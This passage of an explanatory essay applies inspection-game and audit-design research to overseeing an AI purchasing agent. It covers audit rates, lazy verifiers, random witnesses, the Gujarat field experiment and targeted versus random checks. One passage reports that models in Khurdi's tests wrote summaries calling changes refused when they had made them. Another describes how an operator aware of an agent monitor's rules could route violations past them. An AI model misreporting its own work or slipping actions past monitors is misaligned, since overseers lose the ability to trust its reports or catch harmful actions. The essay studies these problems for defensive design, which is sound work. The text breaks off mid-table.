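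Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, worked out how far the second objection goes when the choices are all-or-nothing and the inspector can't promise a rate in advance. A small change in the fine moves only the inspection rate. A large one can move the players to a different equilibrium. For example, imagine a factory that saves $1,000 by switching off its filter and keeps the saving even if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the agency $100, and catching a violation is worth $500 to it. Franckx's formulas then give:

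| Fine | Chance of inspection | Chance that the filter is off |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 100% | 100% |
| $1,200 | 83% | 20% |
| $2,400 | 42% | 20% |

If the fine is $800, paying it every time is cheaper for the factory than running the filter. Raising the fine to $1,200 makes the factory run the filter most of the time, but then doubling the fine only lets the agency inspect less.

Penalties also affect which violations are worth committing. If the purchasing agent's contract takes the deposit for a $1,000 theft but requires only a refund for a $1 overcharge, the operator will occasionally steal $1,000 and will overcharge by $1 on nearly every payment, because the client won't spend $2 to recover $1. Taking the deposit for any overcharge would stop the small ones. Tsebelis's result is therefore a warning about raising a penalty that is already large enough to deter, when the auditor can respond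 by checking less.

### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler studied the case where an inspector announces an inspection probability and must keep to it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Von Stengel describes Maschler's result and extends it to repeated violations.

If the client binds itself to replay 9.1% of segments, the operator gains nothing by stealing occasionally to keep the client interested in checking, because the client will check anyway. At exactly 9.1%, the operator is indifferent between theft and honesty. Maschler assumed it would choose honesty. Later authors justified this by arguing that if the operator stole at 9.1%, the client could announce a slightly higher rate and make theft unprofitable.

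With a binding audit rate, the client pays $182 a day for replays and loses nothing to theft, instead of losing $2,000. A larger deposit now helps too, because doubling it lets the client cut its binding rate to 4.8% and its costs to $95 without making theft worthwhile.

The client should still announce somewhat more than the minimum, because it rarely knows G exactly, and a rate slightly too high wastes a few dollars while one slightly too low can fail completely. At 9%, the operator would gain an average of $10 from each theft and so would steal every time, costing the client about $910 per payment. At 10%, the replays cost $200 a day and deter any theft up to $1,111.

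### A fixed number of visits

Some inspectors can't promise a rate for each day, because they have only a fixed number of visits to make and must catch a violation in the act, as in the earlier example of one visit in ten days. In von Stengel's general solution, the inspector has m visits left for n days, and a violator loses b times the gain if caught. The chance of a visit on the first day is:

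p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

where s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

For two visits in ten days and a penalty equal to the gain (b = 1), s(10, 2) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) = 1 + 9 = 10. The chance of a visit on the first day is therefore 10/56, or about 18%. If the inspector visits that day, only one visit remains for nine days, and the chance on the second day drops to 10%. If not, it rises to 9/46, or about 20%. The chance keeps rising while both visits remain unused, reaching 43% on the eighth day. If both are still unused after that, the inspector visits on each of the last two days.

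These probabilities don't depend on how many violations the other side has planned or already got away with, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to its gain. This is useful because the inspector doesn't know what happened on days without an inspection.

Even with the best schedule, someone planning a single violation can expect to gain 64% (36/56) of its full value. With a penalty of ten times the gain, this falls to 15%.

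Making the schedule binding doesn't change the probabilities or the violator's average gain, but the violator now complies until both visits have happened, then commits the violation without risk of being caught. The inspector still benefits, because caught violations also do harm. If a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, a binding schedule cuts the inspector's expected harm from 0.89 to 0.64 times that of an undetected violation.

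But in 64% of cases, both visits will be over before the last day, and the binding schedule only delays the violation until then. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomisation device. The purchasing agent's client can easily do this with a draw at the end of the day.

### When it is better to stay flexible

A binding rate also has a drawback if it is the same for every case, because the auditor can't look harder when more is missing. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, study violations whose size is visible before the investigation starts, such as an oil spill from a known ship or a hole in a company's accounts. They assume that finding the offender repairs some of the harm, for example by recovering stolen money. An enforcer who responds to the size of the violation then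 gives the offender a reason to keep it small.

In a simple numerical example, a thief can take up to $10,000, and the client can see how much has gone. Investigating with a probability p of finding the thief costs $5,000 × p², so each extra point of probability costs more than the last. Finding the thief recovers all the money. A client who is free to choose will set p at the missing sum divided by $10,000. The thief knows this and chooses how much to take:

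| Penalty on top of repayment | Best binding rate | Client's cost | Theft if client is flexible | Client's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,750 |
| Ten times the sum stolen | 9.1% | $41 | $455 | $444 |

Without a penalty, a thief facing any fixed rate below 100% will take the full $10,000, because at worst the thief has to return it. A flexible client does better in this case, because the thief can lower the chance of being caught by taking less. With a large penalty, a binding rate of 9.1% stops the theft altogether, whereas a flexible client checks less when the sums are small.

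Leshem and Tabbach reach the same conclusion in more general terms, finding that flexibility is better when sanctions are low enough. They favor a binding rate when the cost of each further increase in the chance of detection rises slowly. They suggest that their model may help explain why violence in Mexico grew after President Calderón began a campaign against drug trafficking in 2006, if the gangs had previously held back to avoid attention, though there are many other possible explanations.

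For the purchasing agent, a binding rate is clearly better because the deposit is large, the hundredth replay costs the same $2 as the first, and the client can't see that a payment was dishonest until somebody replays it or a supplier complains. Leshem and Tabbach compare flexibility only with a uniform binding rate. A client could instead bind itself to a rule that sets different rates for payments of different sizes, which would keep some of the benefits of both flexibility and a binding rate.

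### An auditor who never runs the replay

To make its rate binding, the client could pay an outside auditor in advance for 91 replays a day, with public randomness choosing the segments. Once it has paid, the client can't save money by skipping replays, but the auditor can. If the operator is honest, an auditor who reports 91 passes without running any replays saves $182 a day, and the client sees the same reports as it would if the auditor had run them all.

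Designers of blockchain networks, which pay strangers to check each other's work, call this the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove that it has no simple solution if three things are true:

1. The verifier can report only "success" or "fail".
2. Checking honest work always gives "success".
3. Checking costs something.

Under these conditions, no system of rewards and penalties can make it stable for everyone to be honest all the time. To see why, assume such a system exists and that the operator and all the other verifiers are honest. A verifier who does the check will then report "success". A verifier who skips it and reports "success" anyway gets the same payment, because the reports are identical, and saves the cost of checking. The verifier therefore does better by skipping, which contradicts the assumption.

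A bounty for each violation found can make violations rare, although the proof still applies. With a $10,000 bounty, an auditor will spend $2 to replay a segment if more than one payment in 5,000 is dishonest. The operator could steal one payment in 5,000, or about one every five days, without making it worthwhile for the auditor to check. A $1 million bounty would lower the threshold to one in 500,000. But then the operator could steal $1,000, let the auditor find it, lose its $10,000 deposit and split the bounty with the auditor. To prevent this, the bounty shouldn't be larger than what the operator loses.

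### Planted errors and peer prediction

The proof depends on honest work always producing the same report, so one remedy is to plant some errors. The client might add one fake dishonest segment to every 99 real ones and charge the auditor for each fake it misses. A $200 charge makes skipping a segment cost the auditor $2 on average, the same as replaying it. A higher charge makes replaying worthwhile even if the operator never steals. At 91 replays a day, this adds about one segment to replay, which costs about $2.

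The planted segments have to look real, with valid hashes and signatures, or the auditor could spot them without running a replay. Somebody also has to know which segments are fake and keep the list secret. A client can do this easily enough, but it is harder for a network of strangers where nobody has the authority to decide which reports are correct.

Zhao and colleagues' answer for such networks is to combine planted errors with peer prediction, which pays a verifier according to how its report compares with another verifier's. In their worked example, two verifiers check a model's training, which consists of many stages. Half of the stages contain a planted error of type A or type B. Each verifier checks a random half of the stages. The payments, in multiples of the cost of checking one stage, include:

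| Verifier's report | Other reports nothing | Other reports error A | Other reports error B | Other reports cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | +2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
| Error A | −1.54 | +6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| Cheating | −2.20 | +5.80 | +5.80 | +7.40 |

When one verifier is honest, the other does best by being honest too. The honest verifier reports a planted error for 25% of all stages, but for only 17% of those where the other has checked as instructed and found nothing. The payments are based on this difference. After costs, a verifier who follows the rules and truthfully reports "nothing found" makes an average of 0.22, while one who never checks and always reports "nothing found" loses an average of 0.22. These incentives hold as long as real cheating affects less than 4.5% of stages.

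But they depend on the other verifier being honest. If both verifiers skip every check and always report "nothing found", each earns 2.10 per stage, about seven times what honest verifiers make on average, and neither would gain by changing its report if the other didn't. Zhao and colleagues prove that their method can tolerate some malicious or colluding verifiers, but for these payments their formula guarantees this only if they make up no more than about 1.4% of the other verifiers. A client who knows where the planted errors are should therefore penalise missed ones directly and doesn't need peer prediction.

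### How many random witnesses are enough

Another approach is to use several auditors and hope that at least one audits properly. In PeerReview, each machine's log is replayed by a set of other machines, called its witnesses. If all of a machine's witnesses are faulty, they might cover up a violation. Haeberlen and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen witnesses each machine needs to make it very unlikely that all of them are faulty.

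Let N be the number of machines, φ the share that are faulty and ψ the number of witnesses per machine. The calculation has four steps:

1. All the witnesses of a given machine are faulty with probability φ^ψ.
2. The machine has at least one correct witness with probability 1 − φ^ψ.
3. If the sets are independent, every machine has at least one correct witness with probability (1 − φ^ψ)^N.
4. If P_f is the highest acceptable chance that some machine has only faulty witnesses, then (1 − φ^ψ)^N must be at least 1 − P_f.

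Solving for ψ gives:

ψ ≥ ln(1 − (1 − P_f)^(1/N)) / ln φ

If 10% of 1,000 machines are faulty and a one-in-a-million chance of failure is acceptable, each machine needs nine witnesses. An absolute guarantee would take 100. In a network of 10,000 machines, each machine needs only ten, because each extra witness cuts the risk by a factor of ten.

An absolute guarantee would have limited one system that Haeberlen and colleagues tested, a peer-to-peer email service, to about 130 machines on home broadband. They estimated that the network could grow beyond 10,000 machines if witness sets were small and random and machines forwarded only a random share of the log commitments they collected. Machines must not choose their own witnesses, so the system assigns witnesses by identification number and doesn't let machines pick their numbers. Some turnover among witnesses also helps because it breaks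 up any set that happens to be entirely faulty.

The formula counts a witness as correct only if it actually does the replays. With lazy witnesses included in φ, the number needed for 1,000 machines rises quickly:

| Share of witnesses that are faulty or lazy | Witnesses per machine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 18 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 90% | 197 |

For the purchasing agent alone, six random auditors from a pool with 10% bad ones would give the same one-in-a-million risk. If each replayed the same 9.1% sample, they would cost about $1,090 a day. But if replays never find anything, all six have the same reason to skip them, and the 10% figure no longer holds. Sharing one bounty among them would further weaken each auditor's incentive to do the replays. Random assignment is a good defence against a few corrupt auditors, but it can't make up for a payment scheme that rewards auditors for skipping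 the work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested similar remedies on human auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, an auditor could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports, but plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably never took them. The regulator didn't trust the reports and barely reviewed them.

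Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants. According to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the study, 233 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
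- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew about the 20% rate, but the visits themselves were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when the true figure was 59%, as Duflo and colleagues note in a summary of the study. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

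Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. This fits with how the regulator penalizes plants, since it reserves its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. More honest auditing therefore seems to have deterred pollution as well as revealing it.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the treated plants got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, from outside the random comparison, that paying for accuracy in the second year improved the reports further. The cautious choice for the purchasing agent's client is to copy the whole package, which means choosing the auditor itself, paying a fixed fee that covers the replays, repeating a random share of them and rewarding accuracy.

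The repeat checks would need one change. A pollution auditor reports a number, and an invented number will often differ from a second measurement even if the plant is within the limit. A replay auditor reports "pass", and when the operator is honest, a second replay will agree with an auditor who only guessed. The client could instead ask for something that only a replay can produce, such as a hash of the reference copy's state partway through the segment. The log contains hashes only for the two ends, so an auditor who skipped the replay would have to get the answer from the operator. Asking for a hash also removes the first condition of Zhao and colleagues' proof, that the report is just "success" or "fail". If the client repeated 20% of the replays, at about $36 a day, a penalty of just over $10 for each wrong hash would make skipping a $2 replay unprofitable.

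## Adjusting the audit rate to reports, warning signs and past record

A uniform audit rate wastes checks when the auditor can tell in advance where violations are likely. Suppose 50 of the purchasing agent's 1,000 payments in a day are dishonest, and 45 of them are among the 100 payments to new suppliers. An auditor who replays 50 payments chosen at random from the whole log will find 2.5 dishonest ones on average. Choosing all 50 at random from the payments to new suppliers raises the average to 22.5 and still costs $100.

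Targeted checks work only while the operator doesn't shift its violations to places the auditor isn't checking. If the operator learns that the auditor looks only at new suppliers, it can steal through old ones, and the auditor will find nothing. The auditor could use the operator's reports, its past record or oddities in the log to decide where to look, but the operator has some influence over all of these.

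### Reports, and the audits that keep them honest

Economists call the problem of paying to check a claim "costly state verification". Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which one side knows how much money it has made and the other can find out only through a costly audit, as when a firm borrows from a lender who can't see its profits. Without an audit, the firm will claim whatever result leads to the smallest payment, so all unaudited payments must be the same size. If each possible report must be either always audited or never audited, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum in good times, without an audit. When it reports that it did too badly to pay that sum, the lender always audits and accepts less.

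A client can keep an operator honest without auditing every bad report. Suppose an operator's sales agent takes in $1,000 on a good day and $400 on a bad one, and the operator owes the client $600 on a good day and $200 on a bad one. After a good day, the operator keeps $400 by reporting honestly or $800 by claiming a bad day, but if an audit exposes the lie, the client takes the whole $1,000. If the client audits each bad-day report with probability p, an operator who cares only about the average outcome will be honest when (1 − p) × $800 is no more than $400, so auditing half of these reports is enough. Townsend shows that random audits can improve on the best contract that always or never audits a given report, making one side better off without hurting the other.

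Refunds for honest reports can lower the audit rate further. The client could charge $333 on every reported bad day and return all of it if an audit confirms the report. At an audit rate of 40%, an honest operator still pays an average of $200 on a bad day. A liar has a 60% chance of keeping $667, which averages $400, the same amount they would keep by being honest.

In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) worked out efficient schemes for collecting money from somebody of unknown wealth. As reported wealth rises, the payment due before an audit rises and the probability of an audit falls. Low reports need more checks because a rich person would save more by falsely reporting less wealth. *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech article about this research, explains that the efficient scheme would include refunds for people found honest in an audit. Border doubted that such refunds would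 ever become law, partly because equally honest people who weren't audited would get nothing.

The purchasing agent could likewise summarise its own day before the auditor draws the sample. The operator would sign a list of the payments that broke the rules, repay them and keep its deposit. It would lose the deposit only if the auditor found a violation missing from the list. Suppose $1,000 has gone to a company the operator owns. Declaring the payment costs the operator $1,000. Hiding it at an audit rate of 10% costs 10% of $11,000, or $1,100, on average, so the operator does better to declare it.

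Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that self-reporting saves enforcement resources, because nobody has to detect the people who report themselves. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, notes from their analysis that it also benefits people who dislike risk, by replacing an uncertain penalty with a certain one. However, the summary has to arrive before the sample is drawn. Otherwise the operator could wait and declare only the violations in the sample.

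Border and Sobel's result also indicates that auditors should check clean summaries at the highest rate, because the purchasing agent's operator saves most by reporting no violations, just as a taxpayer saves most by reporting a low income. If an auditor responds to declared violations with extra checks, the operator will learn to declare none. Where agents compete for a budget and each wants as much as possible, the auditor should doubt large claims. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study that case for an auditor who can check only some of the claimants. Their best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to what claimants receive.

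All of these schemes need a binding rule, since an auditor who finds only honest reports will be tempted to stop auditing. A language model can also write a false summary without anyone intending to deceive. In Khurdi's tests, some summaries described changes as refused when the models had made them. So the summary can help set the audit rate, but the auditor still has to replay the log.

### Harrington's two groups

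An operator's past record is most useful when the penalty for a single violation is too small to deter it. Heyes lists several reasons why penalties stay small: the law may cap them, the violator may own too little to pay more, and a severe penalty that falls on very few people can look capricious. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a way around such caps. Friesen (2001) restates and extends his proposal in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*.

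Suppose a platform oversees 100 operators. Each is supposed to pay a person to approve new suppliers, which costs $200 a day. The fine for skipping this is at most $300, and the operator keeps the $200 it saved. With a uniform audit rate, operators comply only if p × $300 is at least $200, which takes 67 audits a day. The platform can afford 22 or 23, so it divides the operators into two groups:

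- In the ordinary group, it audits each operator with a probability of 5% a day. A violator pays no fine but moves to the watch group.
- In the watch group, the probability is 40%. A violator pays $300 and stays. An operator who passes an audit has a one-in-eight chance of returning to the ordinary group.

An operator in the watch group saves money in the long run by complying, even though compliance costs $200 a day and the average fine for violating is only $120 a day. An operator that always violates never leaves the group, so it keeps paying $120 a day. An operator that complies has a 5% chance of leaving each day, so it spends 20 days in the watch group on average. It then skips the approvals in the ordinary group for another 20 days, on average, before an audit sends it back. Over those 40 days it pays $4,000, or $100 a day.

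At any time about half of the operators are in each group, so the platform makes 2.5 audits a day in the ordinary group and 20 in the watch group. The same budget achieves less when operators can't move between groups:

| How the platform audits | Audits per day | Operators complying |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 22.5% | 22.5 | 0 |
| A fixed group at 67%, the rest never | 22.5 | About 33 |
| Two groups with movement between them | 22.5 | About 50 |
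| Everyone at 67% | 67 | 100 |

The fine is the only deterrent for operators in the fixed group. Operators in the watch group also want to leave that group, and this added incentive to comply costs the platform nothing.

The drawback is that all 50 operators in the ordinary group are violating. Friesen shows that Harrington's scheme has no advantage over a uniform one when the goal is full compliance, because the ordinary group then needs the same audit rate as under the uniform scheme. Harrington's scheme therefore suits rules where compliance half of the time is worth having, but it is a poor model for preventing theft.

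Friesen's own version moves operators to the watch group at random instead of waiting for an audit to catch them. The platform could move 34% of the ordinary group each day, audit the watch group at 34% and release anyone who passes. That would achieve the same 50% compliance with 17 audits a day. But the platform would audit no one in the ordinary group, so it would have no direct evidence of what happens there. This version also isn't feasible when the compliance target is high or compliance is expensive.

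Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's idea on 114 students. In one setting, compliance cost 200 experimental dollars, while the average fine in the strict group was only 150. The theory predicted that nobody in the strict group would violate if passing an inspection gave a 90% chance of leaving it, and that everybody would if the chance was 10%. The actual violation rates were 37% and 49%, or 29% and 47% among participants with more experience of the game. The prospect of release therefore had an effect, but a much weaker one than predicted. In the lightly inspected group, where the theory predicted constant violation, the rates were 89% and 86%.

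A third group with permanent heavy audits would deter repeat offenders more strongly. But Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspections sometimes wrongly accuse honest firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group. Audits that rely on a reviewer's judgement have this problem, unlike exact replay.

Stored logs also make it possible to penalize cheating by auditing earlier periods. Many regulators can't do this, because past emissions, for instance, have usually gone by the time anyone wants to measure them. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment in which discovered cheating led to audits of either the next two periods or past ones. With audits of later periods, people could cheat until caught and then report honestly until the audits stopped. Audits of past periods prevented this, and compliance was higher. After a failed replay, the purchasing agent's client could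 search the earlier logs for payments to the same supplier and replay those, which would take far less work than replaying every earlier day.

### Good behaviour before a large theft

Rewarding a good record with lighter checks, as many auditors would like to do, can make theft profitable. In the purchasing agent example, an audit rate of 9.1% makes thefts of up to $1,000 unprofitable. If the client cuts the rate to 1% after 30 clean days, the operator can wait until then to steal. Any theft above $101 becomes profitable, and a $1,000 theft has an expected gain of $890. The clean record is weak evidence of how the operator will behave at 1%, because the operator built it at 9.1%, when stealing wasn't profitable.

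The lighter rate does give the operator something to lose. If the operator pays for the replays, going from 91 a day to 10 saves it $162 a day. If getting caught means 100 days back at the old rate, the operator stands to lose $16,200 on top of its $10,000 deposit. At an audit rate of 1%, that raises the largest theft that would be unprofitable from $101 to about $265, still well short of $1,000.

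A client can safely audit an operator with a good record less often only if the original rate was higher than deterrence required, perhaps because the client was unsure how much the operator could gain by cheating. The lower rate also shouldn't apply to payments much larger than any in the record, since the rate needed depends on the payment's value. For example, an operator who has honestly handled a thousand $20 orders has not had the chance to steal $100,000.

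Operators can also escape a bad record by starting again under another name. In the platform's scheme, an operator in the ordinary group who always violates is caught every 20 days on average. If it can register a new company and rejoin the ordinary group for less than $2,000, restarting costs it less than $100 a day, and it has no reason ever to comply. Heyes describes a related practice in which large corporations put their most environmentally risky work into subsidiaries that own very little, and researchers have found evidence of this in the United States.

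The platform could start every newcomer in the watch group, so that a new name brings no advantage. Honest newcomers would then face eight times as many audits as established operators, and some might go elsewhere. A violator might still buy a company with a clean record. To prevent that, the platform would have to attach the record to the people who control the company and check who they are. A new model also needs to start in the watch group, even when the company hasn't changed, because the old record describes different software.

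### Warning signs and a cheap first check

Warning signs in the log can show an auditor which actions to check. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use rules that take little compute to decide when to run a language model check that takes much more. Before an agent acts, the rules check for a suspicious action or sequence of actions, such as access to sensitive data followed by a message to the outside. Only if a rule matches does the language model read the agent's recent history and judge whether the action is harmful. The same model refines the rules beforehand, using earlier failures.

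They tested this on two small simulated cases, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs. In one, an outsider tried to get a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed under the guise of routine maintenance. The combined system caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms, matching a language model that checked every action. It used 82% fewer tokens than that model in the first case and 86% fewer in the second, mostly because it made so few token-heavy checks on harmless runs.

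The results were less clean on a public benchmark of workplace tasks:

| | Every action checked | Rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The rules cut token use by 69% but missed some violations. Fully checking a random 31% of the runs would have used the same number of tokens and detected only about 25% of the unsafe ones. Targeting clearly beat random selection on these recorded runs, but the agents in them had no chance to respond to the rules.

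The detection rates also include cases where the language model refused to examine a harmful record because of its safety training, which Zhang and colleagues counted as alarms. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the combined system detected, 14 depended on a refusal alone. Without refusals, the combined system's detection rate could fall as low as 55.6%, and the full check's as low as 64.2%.

### What happens when the operator knows the rules

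The model caught ten unsafe runs in the benchmark only when it checked every action. In five of them, the rules had let the decisive action through. The five actions were a software upgrade, a command that wasn't on the keyword list, a final report and two clicks in a browser. The recorded agents had no reason to avoid the rules, but an operator who knew the rules could choose such actions deliberately. Zhang and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the monitor to future work.

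Operators can also make violations harder to find without knowing the exact rules. Heyes gives the example of a factory that builds clean but useless sections so that an inspector is less likely to pick the dirty one. An agent could pad its log with trivial segments, which would lower the audit rate if the sample size is fixed and give the auditor more to review if the rate is fixed.

In one of Heyes's own models, more frequent inspections lead firms to choose technology that is harder to inspect, while more thorough inspections lead them to choose technology that is easier to inspect. An agent's operator makes a similar choice when deciding how much of the agent's work to move to outside services that a replay can't reproduce. Heyes's result suggests making fewer but more thorough checks where operators have this choice.

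Keeping the rules secret helps for a time. According to the Caltech article, the US tax authority guarded the formula it used to score returns for audit. But operators can work out some of the rules by seeing which of their segments the auditor opens, and a former employee may reveal the rest.

For this reason, some checks should be spread randomly across everything the rules don't flag. Suppose the purchasing agent's auditor makes 50 checks a day, 40 on the 100 payments that the rules flag and ten on the other 900. The audit rate is 40% for flagged payments, which deters thefts of up to $6,667, but 1.1% for the rest, which deters thefts of only up to $112. An operator who knows the rules will therefore steal through unflagged payments. To deter $1,000 thefts there, the auditor would need about 82 random checks a day, in addition to the 40 targeted ones. Warning signs can reduce the number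 of checks needed to catch careless violators and malfunctioning agents, but they do little to reduce the number of random checks needed against an informed operator.

### Why some checks must be random to measure the violation rate

Targeted checks can't show how common violations are overall. Suppose that over 20 days, 800 checks on flagged payments find 160 violations, while 200 random checks on the others find two. The violation rate is 20% among the flagged payments, or about 20 violations a day, and about 1% among the others, or about nine a day. An auditor who made only targeted checks would miss those nine. One who applied the 20% rate to the whole log would estimate 200 violations a day, when the true number is probably closer to 29.

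Even this estimate is rough, because two violations in 200 checks are consistent with anything from about one to 32 violations a day among the unflagged payments. Ten random checks a day may be too few to show within a month whether a new model has raised the violation rate.

Random checks also supply data for better targeting. The Caltech article reports that every two or three years the US tax authority examined 50,000 randomly chosen returns line by line, then used the results to build its secret scoring formula. Targeted audits alone would have provided little data on the kinds of evasion that the previous formula overlooked.

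Bodkin and colleagues recommend that a portion of audits of AI researchers be random, or random within each part of the organisation, so that auditors can track trends. Auditors may normally drop a planned audit if the early evidence looks reassuring, but they must complete any that were selected at random. Otherwise they would tend to drop the cases that looked safe, and the remaining sample would no longer be representative.

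### Regular and random dates

Fixed schedules raise a similar problem. If an inspector comes every tenth day, a violator who can stop and start at will behaves on that day and cheats on the other nine. If the inspector instead has a 10% chance of coming each day, the risk is the same every day, including the day after a visit. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls such a schedule memoryless and shows how to plan one for a team of five inspectors. The plan must average one visit every five days, and the planner rejects it if the gaps between visits depart too far from the memoryless pattern.

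*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment with vendors who sold hake despite a ban. Inspections followed a predictable schedule in some markets but not others, and their frequency also varied. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when inspections were frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. They also froze fish, another way around the rules, more often under predictable schedules. In those markets, freezing rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second, which suggests that vendors were learning the schedule.

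A random schedule helps only if the dates stay secret. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), one simulated auditor picks four rounds out of twelve at random, but in the main tests the audited firm knows which four, so it can plan around them as easily as around an audit every third round.

Regular dates are better for catching faults that nobody times to avoid a check, such as an agent gradually getting worse at reading invoices. If a fault begins on a random day and lasts until an inspector finds it, a check every tenth day will find it after 5.5 days on average and ten at most. A 10% chance of a check each day leads to the same number of checks on average, but finding the fault takes ten days on average, and about 35% of faults last longer than that. Random dates take longer because they sometimes leave long gaps, and a fault is more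 likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

An auditor who worries about both problems can combine fixed and random checks. A fixed check every 20 days plus a 5% chance of another each day takes about as many checks as either schedule alone. Any fault is then caught within 20 days, and a violator risks being checked on any day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers similar combinations for reviews of AI developers. Periodic reviews are easier to plan and let evaluators compare results over time, while reviews after a major change can cover the periods between them. But the developer has to tell the evaluators about the change, and the two may disagree about whether it calls for a review. Unannounced random checks don't depend on the developer's cooperation in the same way.

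For the purchasing agent's payments, the date of the audit matters much less, because the log preserves the evidence until the midnight draw. Random dates are useful for checking what the log leaves out, such as who is typing at the agent's keyboard or whether an outside supplier database matches the client's list on a given day.

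## How the sampling rate should rise with the stakes

The purchasing agent's log shows the size of each payment before anyone replays it, so the auditor can sample $100,000 payments at a higher rate than $100 ones. Suppose the day's 1,000 payments come in four sizes: 900 of $100, 90 of $1,000, nine of $10,000 and one of $100,000. Suppose too that an operator who diverts a payment gains the full amount, and that replaying the payment always reveals the theft.

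### Proportional and capped penalties

If the penalty grows in step with the gain, one audit rate is enough for payments of every size. Let the loss if caught be a times the gain. G then cancels out of the deterrence condition p ≥ G/(G + L):

p ≥ G / (G + aG) = 1 / (1 + a)

If the penalty is ten times the gain, the sampling rate needed to deter theft is 9.1%, whether the theft is $100 or $100,000. Some real fines work roughly this way. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of China's export control authority, which fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. But such fines are difficult to collect, since an operator who stole $100,000 would owe another $1 million.

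The purchasing agent's operator loses the same $10,000 deposit whatever it steals. The required rate then rises with the payment:

| Payment | Audit rate needed | Payments per day | Average replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.0% | 900 | 8.9 |
| $1,000 | 9.1% | 90 | 8.2 |
| $10,000 | 50% | 9 | 4.5 |
| $100,000 | 91% | 1 | 0.9 |

This schedule costs about $45 a day. A uniform rate high enough to deter the $100,000 theft would cost about $1,820 a day. With the proportional penalty, auditing would cost $182 a day, because an operator who stole $100 would lose only $1,000 instead of the whole deposit.

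Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100, which works like the deposit. With the full fee, deterring a driver takes a detection rate of about 5% for a $5 toll and 17% for a $20 toll.

For thefts much smaller than the deposit, deterring a theft ten times as large requires almost ten times the sampling rate. For thefts above $10,000, the required rate is more than half, and sampling saves very little. Replaying all ten of the largest payments costs $20 a day instead of about $11, and the extra $9 protects the client if it has underestimated the gain from a theft. But if replays catch only 80% of violations, no sampling rate can deter a theft above $40,000.

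### Too few checks to deter every theft

If the auditor can run only ten replays a day, some thefts will stay profitable, and an operator who knows the rates will choose the most profitable one. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this choice with the example of a hospital and an employee who might misuse patients' records. The hospital announces how likely it is to check each access and how severely it will punish misuse. The employee sees the policy, then opens the record that offers the best return. Heavy penalties also harm the hospital by creating a fearful workplace.

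Outside a few special cases, the hospital's best policy leaves every other record either unchecked or exactly as tempting as the one the employee picks. If the hospital checked another record more than it needed to, it could move some of those checks to the one the employee picks. The 2013 model has only one check to allocate. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several, including checks that can cover only some records, as when a manager reviews only their own staff.

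A simple schedule, derived here from the same reasoning, covers the case where a caught violator only has to undo the damage. A violation with harm h then does (1 − p)h of uncaught harm on average. Setting this equal to the same level, v, for every action worth checking gives:

p = max(0, 1 − v/h)

The auditor chooses v so that the rates add up to the number of checks it can afford. Suppose three actions could do $100, $1,000 and $10,000 of harm, and the auditor makes 1.5 checks on average. Including all three would give v = $135 and a negative rate for the $100 action, so that action drops out. For the other two:

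(1 − v/1,000) + (1 − v/10,000) = 1.5, so v ≈ $455

The rates are 0, 0.55 and 0.95. Other ways of spreading the same checks leave the violator a better target:

| How the auditor spreads 1.5 checks | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Worst average uncaught harm |
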